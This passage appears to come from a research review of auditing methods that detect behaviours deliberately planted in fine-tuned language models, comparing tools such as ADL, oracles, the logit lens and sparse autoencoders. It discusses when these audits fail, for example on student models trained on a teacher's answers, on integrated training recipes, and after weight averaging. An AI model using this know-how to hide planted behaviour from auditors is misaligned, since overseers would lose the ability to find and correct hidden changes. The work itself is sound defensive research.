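Szablewski and colleagues also trained 96 "students" to imitate the first models. Each student was a clean model trained on a teacher's answers to prompts, and the teacher showed the planted behaviour. If the teacher was a Gemma model, the student was an OLMo model, and vice versa. This was because a student with the same underlying model as its teacher might pick up more than the text contains, through subliminal learning. Some teachers had not been fine-tuned and instead followed a written instruction to show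 the behaviour.

With expression rates matched again, the oracle identified the behaviour less often in students of trained teachers (16.3 per cent of the time) than in directly trained models (41.1 per cent). The rate for students depended on how the teacher was trained here too. It was 5.6 per cent when the teacher was trained on preference pairs, 21.7 per cent for documents and 28.9 per cent for demonstrations.

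The researchers suggest that the usual training data's odd style makes the behaviour easier to read. A student is trained only on its teacher's answers, which express the same preference in the teacher's ordinary style. This explanation is plausible and fits ADL's evidence about constant subjects and styles. But the experiment didn't vary style alone, and a student's training differs from its teacher's in other ways.

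### Little signal from sparse autoencoders

For the Gemma models, Szablewski and colleagues also tried a published SAE with 16,384 latents. They ran each fine-tuned model and the original on 50 prompts unrelated to the planted behaviour, selected up to 150 latents whose activation had increased the most, and had a language model judge whether each latent's published description was relevant.

Many descriptions will look relevant by chance, so the researchers estimated a noise floor. They used the judge for one behaviour to score models with a different behaviour, then set the floor at the 95th percentile of a distribution fitted to those scores. Only one of 12 models exceeded it, with 6.2 per cent relevant latents against a floor of 5.7 per cent. If none of the 12 had real signal and the scores were independent, the chance of at least one exceeding the floor would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 per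 cent, so one success in 12 is about what we would expect from noise.

All five submarine models in this test exceeded the floor when the prompts were about military topics but didn't mention submarines. The dictionary can apparently represent the behaviour, but its latents aren't active enough on unrelated text. An auditor would first have to guess that military topics were worth trying.

This is a discouraging result for a ready-made SAE on a small model. It is weaker evidence about crosscoders and diff-SAEs, because this SAE learned its latents only from the original Gemma, not from the fine-tuned models. The researchers also tested only one dictionary at one layer and relied on existing descriptions, which may be poor.

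### Damaged models can be harder to read

The evidence so far mostly suggests that artificial training makes changes easier to find. In *How to Train Your Model Organism* (October 2026), Wang, Bau and Wallace report a case where it seems to make them harder to find. They propose that a test model should show its planted behaviour, keep its base model's abilities and produce natural output. They measure naturalness in two ways. For reasoning, a judge tries to tell which model wrote worked answers to school maths problems, and 50 per cent accuracy means that it can't. For activations, they run ADL and count how many of the words it produces relate to the fine-tuning.

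Across 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' OLMo models, the logit lens revealed planted behaviour more easily in models that more closely resembled their base. It worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.76 between its success and the MMLU score. The correlation was 0.61 for the quality of conversation and 0.58 for the naturalness of reasoning.

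One possible reason is that the logit lens relies on a model still storing words in its activations in the usual way. If fine-tuning has changed how it stores them, the lens may return nonsense even though the behaviour is intact. But the correlation doesn't establish a cause, because the 19 models come from three behaviours and seven recipes, and a recipe could affect knowledge and readability separately.

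A larger experiment gives some support. The researchers took 80 Gemma models that another team had trained to follow a hidden rule, such as when to recommend buying a car, and retrained each rule with preference pairs instead of ordinary fine-tuning. The original models had learned to answer with a single "yes" or "no". Their conversation score had fallen by about 14 per cent, and they scored less than half as high as the base model on the study's measure of natural reasoning. Some could no longer explain their decisions at all, so an auditor could not use their explanations as evidence. The logit lens's results tended to improve most on the models whose abilities recovered most, and changes in the validation scores accounted for about a quarter of the variation in that improvement.

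The pattern was less consistent in 163 models with planted medical biases. Among models biased by race, the Jacobian lens revealed more of the bias in those with more medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49). It revealed less in gender-biased models that were better at conversation (−0.40). Retained ability is worth measuring, but it doesn't reliably predict how easy a model will be to audit.

To reduce the damage, Wang, Bau and Wallace recommend training on preference pairs instead of ordinary fine-tuning, then averaging the weights with the base model's. The averaged models had the best combined validation scores for all three medical biases. The age-biased model's reasoning also became harder to distinguish from the base model's as the base model's share of the weights increased.

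Averaging may not make the kind of trace that ADL finds much harder to read. It shrinks the change in the weights and, to a first approximation, shrinks the activation difference without changing its direction. ADL rescales the difference to a normal length before reading it, so a somewhat smaller difference might be just as easy to read. In the discussion of the blog post, one of ADL's developers likewise expects averaging to act like a lower learning rate, whereas mixing in other data removes the incentive to learn the trace from the start.

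### Does mixing help?

The three studies give different advice on mixing. ADL's developers recommend it, Szablewski and colleagues find that it can't be relied on, and Wang, Bau and Wallace advise against adding chat data without a particular reason. Four differences in design could account for much of this:

| | ADL | Szablewski and colleagues | Wang, Bau and Wallace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the same when mixing | Number of planted documents | Expression rate | A minimum expression rate |
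| Unrelated data | Web text | Web text for documents, chat for the rest | Chat |
| Main test of the effect | Words and steering from ADL | Four tools | Naturalness of reasoning |
| Trace before mixing | Strong | Varied widely | Almost none in the medical models |

The most important difference is probably what each team held constant. If a researcher adds web text to a fixed set of planted documents, the planted belief tends to weaken along with the trace. Restoring the belief to its earlier strength takes more planted data or a higher learning rate, which could also restore some of the trace. If so, both results are right, because mixing makes a model harder to read when the amount of planted material is fixed, but much of that effect can disappear once training is adjusted to keep the behaviour equally strong. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and it doesn't easily explain why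 mixing sometimes made the oracle more successful.

The choice of tool also matters. ADL reads the middle layer, where Szablewski and colleagues found almost nothing above the noise with the logit lens. They also took activations from chat prompts and replies rather than from the openings of web pages. Some of their mixed models probably saw the same chat examples repeatedly, because the dataset they used contains many duplicates, and repeated examples imitate broad training less well than varied ones.

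The medical models show that narrow training doesn't always leave a trace. By the ADL measure, every recipe without chat data mixed in scored at least 0.989 out of 1 for naturalness, so mixing had nothing to remove. The training taught the models to choose between answers to exam questions, and a quarter of the examples showed them when not to apply the bias. That pushes a model much less toward representing one subject all the time than training on 40,000 documents about cake does. Mixing in chat data instead made the models' reasoning easier to tell apart from the base model's in all six comparisons, partly because the models had picked up the chat data's habits, such as using bullet points.

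### Does realism make detection harder?

The studies also disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they define realism differently. In the ADL study, a realistic model has learned from varied data and doesn't carry one subject into unrelated contexts. In the perplexity differencing study, a realistic model shows the planted behaviour only in its proper context. Each kind of realism removes the signal that the study's own method uses, so detection with that method is bound to get harder.

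Szablewski and colleagues judge realism by how the behaviour got into the model. Their integrated models were usually harder to read with the oracle and steering, which supports the suspicion that common test models are too easy. Wang, Bau and Wallace judge realism by whether the model still works properly. On the same OLMo models, they find that the logit lens does better on those that still work properly.

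These last two findings are compatible. Training that disturbs a model little can preserve its abilities, and it may also preserve the word-like structure the logit lens needs while leaving few of the stylistic oddities that help an oracle. The integrated recipe also sometimes scored comparatively well on the logit lens. Whether realism helps or hinders detection depends on the kind of realism and the tool. The evidence is strongest for the narrower claim that planting a fact with a large, uniform set of documents makes its subject unusually easy to find.

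That claim affects how to interpret the results for dictionary methods, because Delta-Crosscoder's ten test models carry the same kinds of planted change as ADL's. A latent that fires because the fine-tuned model represents baking on all text would look like a success in that evaluation. For the cake model, steering with the latent did make the base model assert the false temperature, so that latent can't be only a marker of the subject. But the trace may still have made the latent easier to find.

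### What a pass or a fail is worth

Planted changes are still the only ones with a known answer in a real model, and using easy ones can reasonably be defended as a minimum test. If a method can't find a false belief repeated in thousands of documents, nobody should trust it to find a subtle one. On this view, it doesn't matter much that planted changes are unrealistic, as long as nobody treats a pass as proof of anything more. ADL's developers remain optimistic about models with planted changes if researchers make them harder and more realistic.

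Contrary to what the defence assumes, a method that can find a natural change cannot always find a planted one. In Kassem and colleagues' comparison, ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders missed the cake and Kansas models, and Minder and colleagues' version labelled no latents exclusive after medical fine-tuning. Yet on the broad change from base to chat model, the same kind of crosscoder found interpretable latents that accounted for a good part of the difference in behaviour. ADL does better on narrow changes than on broad ones, so neither kind of change is simply easier to find.

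Failure on a planted change therefore supports only the conclusion that the method is unreliable for narrow changes of that kind. Even that conclusion requires evidence that the model shows the behaviour, that the diffing text could have brought it out, and that training hasn't damaged the model in a way that disables the method. Failing on a student or an integrated model is weaker evidence against a method than failing on a model trained on 40,000 documents, because several other methods also fail on student and integrated models.

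Passing a test on a planted change shows that a method can find that kind of change when it is planted by that recipe and expressed at that level. Testing on more recipes makes a pass more informative. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every method on several recipes with matched expression rates, including students of teachers trained on preference pairs. These students are cheap to make but hard to interpret. One oracle succeeded 41.1 per cent of the time on directly trained models but about 6 per cent of the time on these students, so testing it only on directly trained models would have given a very misleading estimate of its performance on the students.

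Passing a test on planted changes is an especially weak reason to trust a method when it finds nothing. ADL named the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91 per cent of the narrow test models, but it found little or nothing after chat tuning, which turns a program that continues text into one that answers questions and refuses requests. A company that ran ADL on a new assistant and found nothing could therefore have missed an important change.
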